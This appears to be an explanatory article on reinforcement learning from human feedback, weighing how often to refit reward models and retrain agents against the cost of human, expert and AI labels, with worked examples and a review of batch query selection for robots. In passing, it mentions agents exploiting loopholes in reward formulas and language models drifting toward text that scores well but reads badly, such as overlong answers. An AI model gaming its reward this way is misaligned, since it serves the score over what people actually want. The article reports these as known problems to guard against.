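# Human labels against training cost: how often to retrain when learning a reward from human preferences

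## Learning a reward from human comparisons, round by round

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a system called the agent learns by trial and error: it acts, a formula written by the designers turns the result into a number called the reward, and a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that well-rewarded behaviour becomes more frequent. RLHF replaces the formula with a reward model, a neural network that scores each output. Developers fit the reward model to people's answers to questions of the form "which of these two is better?" The agent can be a simulated robot or a game-playing program, though recent work has concentrated on language models, whose outputs are written responses.

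Developers can collect all the answers first and train once, or collect them over many rounds, refitting the reward model and retraining the agent between rounds. Using many rounds can reduce the number of answers they need, but it multiplies the computation and leaves people waiting between questions.

### Why people compare

Some goals are hard to write as a reward formula. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023) give the examples of a household robot and a car in busy city traffic in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They also warn that agents exploit loopholes in a badly chosen formula, for instance by leaving a game early to avoid losing points.

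People can also teach a system by demonstration, but this requires someone who can do the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of robots with many joints and bodies unlike a human's. Almost anyone can tell a good backflip from a bad one, even though hardly anyone could control such a robot well enough to demonstrate it.

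That leaves asking people to judge outputs, either by scoring each one or by comparing two. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, tried asking for absolute scores and found that people had trouble drawing fine distinctions consistently. Two people may score the same output differently, and one labeller's scores may shift as they tire. Comparisons need no shared scale, but each choice between two outputs gives at most one bit of information and doesn't show how much better the winner was. Developers therefore need many comparisons, each of which takes a person's time.

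People answer a limited number of comparison queries, and a reward model fitted to their answers (the labels) then scores as many outputs as the training algorithm requires. Christiano and colleagues use a reward model because the agents they consider need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and rewarding each action directly would take too much human time.

### From answers to scores

To get from choices to scores, developers need an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is a model for paired comparisons that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) for the score of output A. Then

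P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A)))

where exp(x) is the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Equal scores give 50%. If A's score is 1 higher than B's, then exp(−1) is 0.368 and the probability is 1/1.368, or about 73%. A gap of 2 gives 88% and a gap of 4 gives 98%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to the Elo ratings of chess, in which the difference between two players' points estimates the chance that one beats the other.

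Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, derives the formula from an older one in which each item has a positive strength and the probability that A wins is A's strength divided by the sum of both strengths. Setting each strength to exp(r) gives the version above. Only the difference between two scores therefore affects the predicted choice. Scores of 3 and 2 predict the same choices as scores of 103 and 102, so a score on its own has no meaning. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore recommends checking a reward model on comparisons held back from the fitting, along with the behaviour it leads to, and advises against reading the raw score as an absolute measure of quality.

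Fitting means finding the scores under which the labels people actually gave are most probable. For one label, let C be the chosen output and R the rejected one. The loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the choice:

loss = −log P(C preferred to R) = log(1 + exp(r(R) − r(C)))

In the earlier example, where A is ahead by 1, the loss is 0.31 if the person picks A and 1.31 if they pick B. The size of the loss's slope with respect to the gap is 0.27 if they pick A and 0.73 if they pick B, so a label that disagrees with the model's prediction produces a correction about 2.7 times as large as one that agrees. Over many labels, the corrections in the two directions balance. If 73 of 100 people choose A over B, the total loss is lowest at a gap of almost exactly 1.

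If all 100 choose A, there is no such balance, and the loss keeps falling as the gap grows without limit. Developers have several ways to limit the gap. Lambert notes that they commonly make only one pass through the labels. Christiano and colleagues assume a 10% chance that a person answers at random, which caps every predicted probability at 95%.

The reward model is a network that scores every output with the same parameters, so a label on one pair also shifts the scores of similar outputs. For language tasks, developers usually start from an existing language model and add a small final layer that turns its internal representation of a response into a single number. The formula extends easily to video clips of a robot, where a clip's score is the sum of the scores of its moments. It also extends to a choice among four texts, where the probability of each is its exp(r) divided by the sum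 of all four exp(r) values. Ziegler and colleagues used this version so that a labeller could read a long prompt once and judge more than two responses to it.

### Training the agent on the scores

Once the reward model is fitted, the developers can train the agent for a while without new human comparisons. The agent produces outputs and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm then adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing the next action or word, to make higher-scoring outputs more likely.

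A language model pushed hard towards a high score can start producing badly written text that still scores well. Developers usually limit this by penalizing distance from the starting model. They subtract β · log(π/ρ) from each score, where π is the probability that the language model now gives to the response, ρ is the probability that the starting model gave to it, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If a response has become ten times as likely, the deduction is 2.3β. According to Ziegler and colleagues, one reason for the penalty is to keep the language model near the range where the reward model is valid.

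### One round and its four costs

A round is one cycle of choosing queries, collecting labels and updating the reward model, the agent or both. Developers sample outputs from the current agent and pair them either at random or by a selection rule, a formula that picks the queries whose answers are expected to be most informative. *Model-Based Preference Optimization*, a set of Stanford lecture slides by Truong, describes a rule that uses a committee of three models. Suppose the models put the probability that the left-hand output wins at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.3 for pair X, and at 0.8, 0.9 and 0.7 for pair Y. If each model's prediction counts as a vote, the committee splits two to one on X and agrees on Y, so the rule selects X for a person to label. Disagreement between models is a better signal than a prediction near 50%, because a pair can be a true toss-up on which people will keep differing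 however many of them answer.

People then label the chosen pairs. The developers fit the reward model to these labels and train the agent on the model's new scores. The updated agent produces the outputs for the next round. The four steps require different resources.

| Step | What grows with the number of labels | What recurs every round |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the queries | Generating and scoring candidate outputs for each query | Little, apart from preparing the selection rule |
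| Human labelling | The labellers' time and pay | The wait for answers to come back |
| Fitting the reward model | Each pass through the labels | Loading and checking the model; a repeat of all earlier labels if the fit starts afresh |
| Training the agent | Almost nothing | The whole training run |

Small rounds are expensive because each one includes training the agent. Training time depends on how many outputs the algorithm needs to sample and score, so a run after ten new labels can take as long as one after ten thousand. The round cost, F, covers everything a round needs regardless of how many labels it collects, including waiting time. It is measured in the price of one label, so F is 200 if a round uses computation and time worth 200 labels. Treating F as constant is a simplification, because in some schemes later rounds cost more than earlier ones.

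### From one large batch to one label at a time

The batch size, b, is the number of labels that developers collect in one round. (Machine learning papers also use the term for the number of examples used in each parameter update.) A team with a budget of 1,000 labels can collect them all at the start in one round (b = 1,000), or spread them over four rounds of 250, 100 rounds of ten, or 1,000 rounds of one (b = 1).

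Papers name these protocols differently, so the batch size is a safer guide than the name. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) uses "offline RLHF" for a single large batch, "periodic RLHF" for a few large batches, and "online RLHF" for many small batches with small adjustments. *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation* (2025) calls any method "online" if its set of labels grows during training, and "batch-online" if it processes thousands of responses at a time.

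*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes online RLHF with one label per step: draw one prompt, sample two answers from the current policy, obtain one label, fit the reward model to all labels so far, and optimise the policy on the result. Followed literally, collecting 1,000 labels would take 1,000 reward-model fits and 1,000 policy optimisations, though the same text later merges the fit and the optimisation into a single update. Labelling and training can also overlap, as they did when Christiano and colleagues first used the method with deep networks, and then a round has no clear beginning or end.

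### Starting again or carrying on

How much training a round needs depends heavily on where the training starts. Retraining from scratch means resetting the reward model or the agent to its initial parameters in each round and training on all the labels so far. For a language model, those parameters usually come from a model that has already learned to write rather than from random values, so "scratch" means the state before any human labels. An incremental update keeps the current parameters and adjusts them with the newest labels.

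Retraining the reward model from scratch treats all labels the same, whatever order they arrived in, but it takes more compute as labels accumulate. With equal batches, the tenth fit covers ten times as many labels as the first. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, describe a compromise that keeps the training set the same size in every round by sampling from each earlier batch. An incremental update takes even less compute because it trains on only the new batch, but it doesn't ensure that the model still fits the earlier labels.

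Developers must also choose whether to restart the agent or continue training it, and the risks differ from those for the reward model. Restarting discards all the computation from previous rounds. Continuing avoids that loss, but Wolf and colleagues warn that bad habits from an early, faulty reward model may be impossible to unlearn, and that an agent which has already narrowed its range of outputs may have little room left to improve. Developers can make the two decisions independently, for example by refitting the reward model from scratch while continuing to train the existing agent.

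### Why more rounds can help

One reason to accept the extra rounds is that later queries can use earlier answers. Suppose the labels so far imply that A's reward is 2 higher than B's, and B's is 2 higher than C's. The model then gives A a 98% chance of beating C, so asking a person to compare them would add little information. A team that wrote all its queries in advance could not have known this and might well have included that pair. Asghari and colleagues likewise note that, under their own selection rule, a ranking of queries goes out of date because new labels change how informative each pair is.

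The other reason is distribution shift. As the agent's behaviour changes, the reward model must score outputs unlike those in its training data. Suppose the starting agent writes answers of 50 to 150 words, and people mostly choose the longer of two because it leaves less out. A reward model can fit those labels well by scoring length. The agent then learns to write 600-word answers, which are far longer than readers want, and no label covers answers that long. Lambert lists a bias towards length among the known problems of RLHF. New labels on the 600-word answers would correct the scores, but nobody can collect them until the agent starts writing such answers.

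These benefits come from different steps of the round, so they require different amounts of training. Choosing queries based on earlier answers requires an up-to-date reward model, but the agent doesn't have to change. To correct for distribution shift, developers must train the agent enough to change its behaviour, though they can still pair its outputs at random. A team can therefore refit a small reward model after every label and still train the agent only a few times. How often the agent needs retraining depends largely on how much training changes its behaviour. If the change is slight, the original labels still describe its outputs fairly well.

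## Why one label per round saves labels and costs computation

An invented example illustrates the trade-off with exact numbers. A person has one favourite length for an answer, somewhere between 1 and 1,024 words. The further an answer's length is from that favourite, the less they like it, and they never make a mistake when choosing. A developer shows them two adjacent lengths, such as 400 and 401 words. If they pick 400, their favourite is 400 or less, and if they pick 401, it is 401 or more.

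### Finding one length among 1,024

With only one round, the developer has to ask about all 1,023 pairs of neighbours. If the developer left out the pair 400 and 401, a person whose favourite is 400 and a person whose favourite is 401 would answer all the other queries identically.

A second round cuts the total to 62 comparisons. The developer first asks 31 evenly spaced comparisons, which divide the 1,024 lengths into 32 groups of 32. The answers show which group contains the favourite, and 31 more comparisons find it there. With three rounds, nine comparisons narrow the search to at most 103 lengths, nine more narrow it to at most 11, and ten identify the favourite, for a total of 28. With ten rounds of one comparison each, every answer halves the number of lengths left.

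A round of b comparisons makes b + 1 groups. Over R rounds, the product of these group counts must be at least 1,024. The developer needs the fewest labels when the rounds are about equal in size, roughly R × (1,024^(1/R) − 1) in total. The theory of dueling bandits has a related law for noisy comparisons. Each round also has a round cost F, so the total cost in labels is the number of labels plus R × F.

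| Rounds | Labels in each round | Labels in all | Total if F = 2 | Total if F = 20 | Total if F = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 | 1,023 | 1,025 | 1,043 | 1,223 |
| 2 | 31, 31 | 62 | 66 | 102 | **462** |
| 3 | 9, 9, 10 | 28 | 34 | **88** | 628 |
| 4 | 4, 5, 5, 5 | 19 | 27 | 99 | 819 |
| 5 | 3 each | 15 | **25** | 115 | 1,015 |
| 10 | 1 each | 10 | 30 | 210 | 2,010 |

Ten rounds use the fewest labels, but at F = 20 they cost more than twice as much as three rounds. The second round saves 961 labels, the third 34, the fourth nine, the fifth four, and each later round one. An extra round lowers the total cost only if it saves more than F labels, so the best number of rounds falls as F rises. It is ten when F is below 1, five when F is between 1 and 4, four between 4 and 9, three between 9 and 34, and two between 34 and 961. Above 961, a single round of 1,023 labels costs least.

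### When people make mistakes

Real labels contain errors and disagreements. In *Human or Synthetic?* (Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues, 2026), two team members judged the same 50 pairs of chat responses and the same 50 pairs of summaries. They agreed on 80% of the response pairs and 60% of the summary pairs. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of AI systems on professional tasks, experienced professionals compared work from their own occupations and agreed 71% of the time.

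Suppose the person in the length example answers correctly 90% of the time, so that two such people would agree on 82% of pairs. The chance that all the answers in a ten-round search are right is 0.9^10, or 35%, and a single wrong answer sends the search into the wrong half. If the developer instead puts each question to five such people and takes the majority answer, that answer is right 99.1% of the time, and the chance that all ten are right rises to 92%. This takes 50 labels but still only ten rounds, because the five people can answer at the same time.

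If every comparison in the table needs five answers, the number of labels grows fivefold while F stays at 20. The total is then 200 for three rounds, 175 for either four or five, and 250 for ten. With this noise, somewhat more rounds are better, though a large batch needs fewer than five answers per comparison. In a batch of 31 comparisons, the correct answers are all "longer" below the favourite and all "shorter" above it, so a lone wrong answer usually stands out from its neighbours and the developer can often correct it without repeating any comparisons.

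Errors also become more common as the two options get closer in score. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if a 400-word text scores 0.01 higher than a 401-word text, people choose it 50.25% of the time. The developer would need about 108,000 answers to have a 95% chance that the majority was right. With real people, it makes more sense to compare lengths that are much further apart and accept an approximate favourite.

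### Fitting the same labels again

So far F has been the same in every round. Retraining the reward model from scratch makes each round cost more than the last. With N labels in R equal rounds, the first fit covers N/R labels, the second covers 2N/R, and the last covers all N. Altogether, the fits process

(N/R) × (1 + 2 + … + R) = N(R + 1)/2 labels.

For N = 1,000, training processes 1,000 labels in total with one round, 5,500 with ten batches of 100, and 500,500 with one label per round. Incremental updates that use each label once would process 1,000 in all three cases.

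This multiplier adds less money than its size suggests. *Balancing the Budget* (2025) reports that fine-tuning a language model with 8 billion parameters on 10,000 examples took about an hour on a graphics processor (GPU) that rented for $1.75 an hour. That is $0.000175 per example (the $0.00001 printed in the paper is an error). If fitting a reward model costs about the same per example, processing 500,500 labels costs $88 and processing 5,500 costs about $1. If starting and checking each fit takes another five minutes of GPU time, a thousand fits would add about $146.

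Training the agent usually costs far more, and R rounds need R training runs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives an example budget for a language model with 70 billion parameters. A run of 10,000 steps at 45 seconds each takes 125 hours. On 64 A100 GPUs at $1.20 per GPU-hour, it costs $9,600, or about $7,500 if generating and training overlap. In the same guide, a trial run on an 8-billion-parameter model costs about $200. At these prices, ten runs would cost $2,000 on the small model and $96,000 on the large one. With one run for each of 1,000 labels, the totals would be $200,000 and $9.6 million.

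A reward model takes much less computation to train than a policy. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that fitting one to a full set of language-model comparisons took about an hour and a half on a single H100, a more recent GPU than the A100. The gap is narrower in small simulated control tasks, where the same paper's agents trained in about an hour on two CPU cores and its reward models in about half an hour on a shared GPU.

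An agent's training runs can also grow longer from round to round. In their periodic method, Asghari and colleagues retrained the reward model and the language model from scratch in each round, so each run covered more data than the last. They report that shorter periods between rounds give better results, but that the repeated training becomes "computationally onerous".

### People who wait

Labellers have nothing to answer while the computer works. *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) describes this problem for robots, where even choosing the next query can take a minute or more. It proposes batches of queries partly so that people don't have to wait before every question.

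If developers pay labellers during the wait, it costs as much as the labels they could have produced in that time. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), workers classified 5,000 TikTok comments for £234 in wages at £9 an hour, or about 19 seconds per label. Paying one of these workers for a 90-minute wait would cost as much as nearly 300 labels. The professionals in Patwardhan and colleagues' study took 109 minutes on average to grade a question for the first time, so the same wait would cost less than one of their labels.

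Developers can avoid paying labelers for idle time by giving them other work or by recruiting again for each round, but the project then takes longer. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that crowdworkers, people hired for small tasks through an online platform, finished each study within two days, while students took several weeks. If every round took two days, 20 rounds would take 40 days, not counting training time.

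### The price of a label

An ordinary human comparison costs roughly a dollar. Banerjee and colleagues estimate that collecting such data again would cost $1.30 to $1.55 per sample, counting only the labellers' pay. They divide the $60,000 or more that an earlier project paid its crowdworkers in 2022 by the number of samples collected. *Balancing the Budget* uses an older estimate of $0.50 to $1.00. Simple classification is cheaper, and the TikTok labels cost $0.083 each.

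Expert labels cost much more, mainly because they take longer. Patwardhan and colleagues value the 109 minutes at $86 using median wages, which they note probably understate the market rate for people this experienced. Their graders had to read a request, its reference files and at least two finished pieces of work.

Other expert comparisons are much quicker. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practising lawyers make 1,530 comparisons and give 1,539 scores using lists of criteria. They valued the lawyers' time at $125 or $1,000 an hour, depending on how each lawyer was recruited. The total was about $48,500, an average of $16 per judgement. Comparisons took less than half as long as scoring, so the time for each comparison was worth about $10 at most on average, if the same mix of lawyers did both tasks.

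Another language model can also supply the labels. Banerjee and colleagues paid about one cent for each labelled pair of chat responses and two cents for each pair of summaries, including the cost of generating the texts. Nearly all of the money went on judging, because they collected 32 votes from the judge model on every pair. *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* estimates $0.36 per example for GPT-5.2 Pro, a commercial model, compared with at most $0.0025 for a model run on the researchers' own machines. Labels from the best commercial models can therefore cost nearly as much as a crowdworker's, but most AI labels cost far less.

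### What one round costs in labels

GPU time became more expensive during 2026. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites figures from the data firm Silicon Data showing that an H100 rented for just under $2 an hour in January and close to $3 by August, while the newer B200 cost $5.50 to $5.80. Ornn's data show a smaller rise in H100 rents, 35% since January, according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight*. List prices can be higher, and the cloud company Nebius raised its on-demand H100 rate to $4.50 on 1 October, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices*.

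At $3 an hour, the reward-model fit from *ResponseRank* costs $4.50. Dividing this cost and the two agent budgets by the price of a label gives an estimate of F. The numbers in brackets in the table are the numbers of rounds that would be cheapest in the length example.

| Work done in each round | Cost | F in ordinary human labels ($1.30) | F in expert labels ($86) | F in AI labels ($0.01) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
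| Refit the reward model only | $4.50 | 3.5 (5 rounds) | 0.05 (10 rounds) | 450 (2 rounds) |
| Train an agent with 8 billion parameters | $200 | 154 (2 rounds) | 2.3 (5 rounds) | 20,000 (1 round) |
| Train an agent with 70 billion parameters | $9,600 | 7,400 (1 round) | 112 (2 rounds) | 960,000 (1 round) |

These figures are rough and probably too low, because they leave out idle time, engineers' pay, failed runs and the tests that developers run on each new agent. The $1.20 rate used for the largest budget is for spare GPU capacity that the provider can take back at short notice, and A100 rents have risen this year. Still, F varies so widely between the cells that an error of a factor of two or three would not change most of the pattern. Christiano and colleagues already judged the costs of computation and ordinary labels comparable in 2017.

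### Expensive labels and cheap ones

In the length example, the third round saves 34 labels, which would cost $2,924 from experts, $44 from crowdworkers, or 34 cents from a language model. Only the saving on expert labels would cover a $200 agent run. A team paying for expert labels should therefore use more rounds, while a team using AI labels should use fewer, larger ones.

Project size also matters, because real reward models need far more labels than this example uses. If a second round saved 20,000 ordinary human labels, it would save $26,000, more than enough to pay for a $9,600 agent run. If those were AI labels at one cent each, it would save only $200.

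Cheap labels favour larger batches only while more labels of the same kind keep helping. Banerjee and colleagues trained three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on human or AI-labelled data at matched budgets. Most of the improvement from AI-labelled data came within the first few hundred dollars, and the gains levelled off before $1,000. With the largest AI-labelled set, one model's win rate on helpfulness fell from 0.876 to 0.794. Human data on general helpfulness needed $13,000 to become competitive, and on summaries it never caught up.

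Past that point, a developer with money left has little reason to buy more of the same labels. Banerjee and colleagues' experiments don't show whether another round would be a better use of the money, because a separate model generated all the AI-labelled pairs before training began. Nobody collected new labels on the trained models' outputs, so the experiments couldn't correct for distribution shift.

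When labels cost a cent, the cost of preparing the queries also matters more. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), a study of selection rules, generated every candidate response and AI label before simulating the rounds, because both steps took a lot of computation. In normal use, only the selected responses would need labels, but developers would still have to generate the candidates that were never selected. An AI label may cost too little for the money saved on labels to cover generating those extra candidates.

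### When one label per round saves nothing

Asking one question at a time helps only if the answers lead to better questions. In the length example, a developer could compare 1 word with 2, then 2 with 3, and so on until the person preferred the shorter text. If the person's favourite length is close to 1,024 words, this takes about as many labels as the single large batch, and each label needs its own round.

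More reasonable rules can also do worse than choosing pairs at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated 100 items with known quality and gave most of their methods about 550 comparisons. Some methods used the Swiss system from chess tournaments, which pairs items with similar scores in each round. A hybrid method that switched from random pairs to Swiss rounds estimated quality less accurately than random pairs with an ordinary Bradley–Terry fit. Only the methods that used Swiss rounds from start to finish did consistently better than that baseline.

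The scoring method may explain much of the hybrid's failure. The hybrid used Elo updates, in which the order of the comparisons affects the final scores, and Elo also did worse than Bradley–Terry when both used random pairs. A team that adds rounds but also switches to a weaker scoring method can therefore need more labels than before.

Noise can also make a single label too weak to change which question is best to ask next. In the earlier example, two texts had a score gap of 0.01. If the developer starts with no idea which is better, one answer raises the probability that the chosen text is better from 50% to 50.25%, so the most informative next question will almost certainly stay the same. The developer could collect 100 answers before updating and lose very little.

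Finding the most informative query can be difficult. A robot's movements vary continuously, so the computer has to search infinitely many possible pairs of movements, and it can settle on a pair that is better than similar pairs but far from the best. Bıyık and Sadigh compared batches with one query at a time on five simulated tasks. Choosing one query at a time did poorly on two tasks, landing a spacecraft and tossing a ball, and Bıyık and Sadigh suspect that this kind of search was the reason. Their batch methods instead chose from 500,000 pairs sampled in advance, so the two approaches differed in search method as well as batch size.

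## Robot preferences: one question at a time against batches of ten

Bıyık and Sadigh describe a trade-off, when a robot learns from comparisons of its movements, between the number of queries and the time it takes to generate each one. With their batches of ten, the waits are shorter but the robot learns somewhat less from each label.

Almost all the computation in each round here goes into choosing the queries. The computer doesn't train an agent between rounds, and updating the reward model takes little computation because it has only three to six parameters.

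### Learning a handful of weights

Bıyık and Sadigh work with short robot movements, called trajectories. They describe each trajectory by a few hand-written numbers, its features. For a simulated car, these cover its position in the lane, speed, heading and distance from another car. The reward is a weighted sum of the features:

r(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … 

where φ₁(A) is the first feature of trajectory A and w₁ is its weight. The computer has to learn only the weights. Since the sum is linear, the predicted answer to a query depends only on the differences between the two trajectories' features. The Bradley–Terry formula turns the weighted sum of those differences into a probability.

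The weights are unknown at the start, so the computer keeps a sample of 1,000 possible sets of weights. After each round of answers, it draws a new sample in which sets that predicted the answers well are more common.

The selection rule, called volume removal, comes from *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues, 2017). Each possible set of weights has a share of the total belief. An answer multiplies each share by the probability that the set gave to that answer, and the volume removed is the total belief lost. The person's answer isn't known in advance, so the computer takes the smaller of the volumes that the two possible answers to a query would remove, and picks the query for which this is largest.

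Suppose only four sets of weights are possible, each with a quarter of the belief.

| Query | Chance that the left-hand option wins, under each set | Removed if the person picks left | Removed if the person picks right | Smaller amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **0.5** |
| Y | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 |

The rule selects X, because either answer to it removes half of the belief. With Y, the more likely answer removes only 0.3.

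### Why the ten best queries make a poor batch

In a batch, the computer has to choose all ten queries before it receives any answers. The ten highest-scoring queries are likely to be near copies of each other, since a small change to a pair of trajectories barely changes the pair's score.

As in the length example, if the person never makes a mistake, ten well-chosen queries in sequence can narrow 1,024 possible sets of weights to one, while ten copies of the same query leave 512. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, the copies would help confirm the answer to that query, but they would still test only one way of dividing the sets.

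The computer needs queries that are both informative and different from each other, but finding the best possible batch is impractical. Bıyık and Sadigh sample 500,000 pairs of trajectories at random and keep the 200 with the highest individual scores. Bıyık, Anari and Sadigh (2024) calculate in *Batch Active Learning of Reward Functions from Human Preferences* that even 200 queries can form about 2.25 × 10^16 different batches of ten.

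### Four ways to choose a batch

Bıyık and Sadigh propose four shortcuts. An invented example with six queries and a batch of two shows how the shortcuts differ. The queries lie along a line, and the distance between two of them measures how different they are.

| Query | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 0 | 2 | 5 | 11 | 12 | 15 |
| Individual score | 0.44 | 0.41 | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.46 |

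**Greedy selection** takes the queries with the highest individual scores, here D and E. They are almost the same question, so the second answer adds little to the first.

**Medoid selection** divides the queries into as many groups as the batch has places and takes the medoid of each group, the member with the smallest average distance to the others. Here the groups are {A, B, C} and {D, E, F}, and their medoids are B and E. The batch is now varied, but it includes B, which has the lowest score, because scores only determine which queries are preselected.

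**Boundary medoid selection** keeps only the queries on the outer edge, those that a rubber band stretched around all the points would touch, and then applies medoid selection to them. On a line, the edge is just the two end points, A and F. They are as far apart as possible, but the method has discarded E, the best query.

**Successive elimination** finds the two queries closest together, drops the one with the lower score, and repeats until the remaining queries fill the batch. D and E are closest, and D has the lower score, so the method drops D. It then drops B (paired with A), F (paired with E) and C (paired with A). This leaves A, the best query, and E, which is far from A and has a reasonable score.

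In the robot tasks each query has three to six coordinates instead of one, but the steps are the same.

### Labels and seconds

Bıyık and Sadigh first compared the methods on an artificial linear system whose features the computer could set directly. A simulated person with known weights answered the queries, with some random errors. They measured success by how closely the direction of the learned weights matched that of the true weights.

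Choosing queries one at a time led to the most learning from a given number of labels. Among the batch methods, successive elimination did best, followed by boundary medoids, medoids and greedy selection, and all four did better than random queries. Over ten runs, successive elimination was significantly better than medoids and greedy selection, but its lead over boundary medoids could have been due to chance.

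They also timed five simulated tasks. The first two columns of numbers show their average times per query, and the last column is the batch time multiplied by ten.

| Task | One query at a time | Successive elimination, per query | Successive elimination, per batch of ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver (steering a car) | 79.2 s | 5.5 s | 55 s |
| Lunar Lander (landing a spacecraft) | 177.4 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |
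| Mountain Car (driving up a hill) | 96.4 s | 3.8 s | 38 s |
| Swimmer (moving a jointed body) | 188.9 s | 4.1 s | 41 s |
| Tosser (throwing into a basket) | 149.3 s | 3.9 s | 39 s |

On every task, the computer prepared a batch of ten queries in less time than it needed for a single query. The four batch methods took about the same time, so successive elimination gave better results with almost no extra time.

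If a person takes 20 seconds to answer, one label on Driver takes about 99 seconds when queries come one at a time and 25.5 seconds when they come in batches. Batches therefore finish sooner unless they need more than 3.9 times as many labels on Driver, or 8.7 times as many on Swimmer. Several people who share the same preferences can also divide a batch between them, which is impossible when each query depends on the previous answer.

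### Two different searches

Choosing one query at a time did poorly on Lunar Lander and Tosser, and the search for the best query may be the reason. That search adjusts every action in both trajectories to raise the score.

The shape of the score probably affects the difficulty of the search more than the number of values the search has to adjust. The task settings in Bıyık (2022), *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, list 20 action values for a pair of trajectories in both Driver and Lunar Lander, and only eight in Tosser. Yet the search failed on Tosser and not on Driver.

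The comparison of times is also uneven, because only the batch methods used pairs sampled in advance. Bıyık and Sadigh acknowledge this possible bias but reply that the advance sampling is easy to split across computers. They add that even with such pairs, the one-at-a-time method would have to draw new weights and search the pairs again after every answer, and it can't do this for several queries at once.

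Their timings allow a rough check. Preparing a batch includes drawing new weights and scoring all 500,000 pairs, which is all the work needed to choose one query from them. Choosing one query at a time this way should therefore take no longer than preparing a batch, about 55 seconds on Driver and 41 on Swimmer. On Driver, the change of search would account for only a small part of the 14-fold difference in time per query, and batching for the rest. On Swimmer, the change of search alone would make each query 4.6 times faster, and batching would make it another ten times faster.

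Biyik and colleagues accept in their 2024 paper that choosing one query at a time would beat their best batch method if both used the sampled pairs, but they consider it too slow. The poor results of one-at-a-time selection on Lunar Lander and Tosser are therefore evidence against a particular search method, not evidence that batches make better use of labels.

### A guarantee for the worst case

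Bıyık and Sadigh also prove that, with batches of b, greedy selection and successive elimination remove at least 1 − ε times as much volume as the best adaptive strategy if they may ask b × ln(1/ε) times as many queries. Sadigh and colleagues proved a result of the same form in 2017 for one query at a time, without the factor b.

For ε = 0.05, ln(1/ε) is about 3, so choosing queries one at a time removes at least 95% as much volume within 60 queries as the best strategy removes with 20. With batches of ten, the theorem's upper bound for the same result is 600 queries.

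The factor of ten arises because the proof counts only one useful query per batch. The query with the highest individual score always stays in the batch, since greedy selection takes it first and successive elimination drops a query only in favour of one with a higher score. The proof includes the volume that this query would remove alone and assumes that the other nine remove nothing, so 60 batches count as 60 useful queries.

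This makes the theorem a poor forecast of how many labels a real project needs. A batch of ten copies of the best query would satisfy it just as well. Greedy selection has the same guarantee as successive elimination, although it came last of the four in the linear system. The theorem doesn't cover the two medoid methods, because they can discard the best query, as boundary medoids did with E. The theorem alone also couldn't justify using batches on Driver. With 20-second answers, if batches needed ten times as many labels, they would take more than twice as long as asking one question at a time.

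Other batch methods have much stronger guarantees. *Adaptivity in Adaptive Submodularity* (2019) gives a batch method for problems with diminishing returns, where each query adds less as more answers come in. The method achieves nearly 63% of the value of the best fully sequential method, and the number of rounds it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of queries asked times the logarithm of the number available. Going from 100 queries to 10,000, with the same number available, would therefore double the bound on rounds, while asking one at a time would take 100 times as many rounds.

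### Ten people at the controls

To test the method on real preferences, Bıyık and Sadigh recruited ten people. Each answered 150 queries for Driver and 150 for Tosser, in batches of ten chosen by successive elimination. The researchers looked at the behaviour that the learned weights produced and judged that about 70 queries were enough for safe and sensible driving, and 100 for reasonable results in tossing.

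Most people wanted similar driving, but two differed on collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other saw some collisions as near misses, acceptable for keeping up speed. In Tosser, people could choose either of two baskets, and the learned weights reflected which one they chose. Some people were unsure how to compare throws that landed between the baskets, and the weights learned for them remained less certain.

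At the average times in the table, preparing 70 Driver queries would take about six and a half minutes in batches, compared with 92 minutes one at a time. Even if choosing them one at a time halved the number of queries, the computer would need 46 minutes. The study had no group that received queries one at a time, so it can't show how many labels that would have saved.

### A new selection rule and a fifth batch method

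The longer 2024 paper drops volume removal from its simulations. Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) had found in *Asking Easy Questions* that the rule gives its highest possible score to a query with two identical options. In the earlier example, all four sets of weights give each option in such a query a 50% chance. Either answer removes half of the belief, as it does for X, but the person's choice reveals nothing.

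Volume removal also favours pairs that people can hardly tell apart. If a robot could move at any speed up to 10 metres a second, a person might have to choose between 4.9 and 5.1. Its replacement, mutual information, is the uncertainty in the computer's prediction of the answer minus the person's own uncertainty. It is 0.53 bits for X and zero for two identical options.

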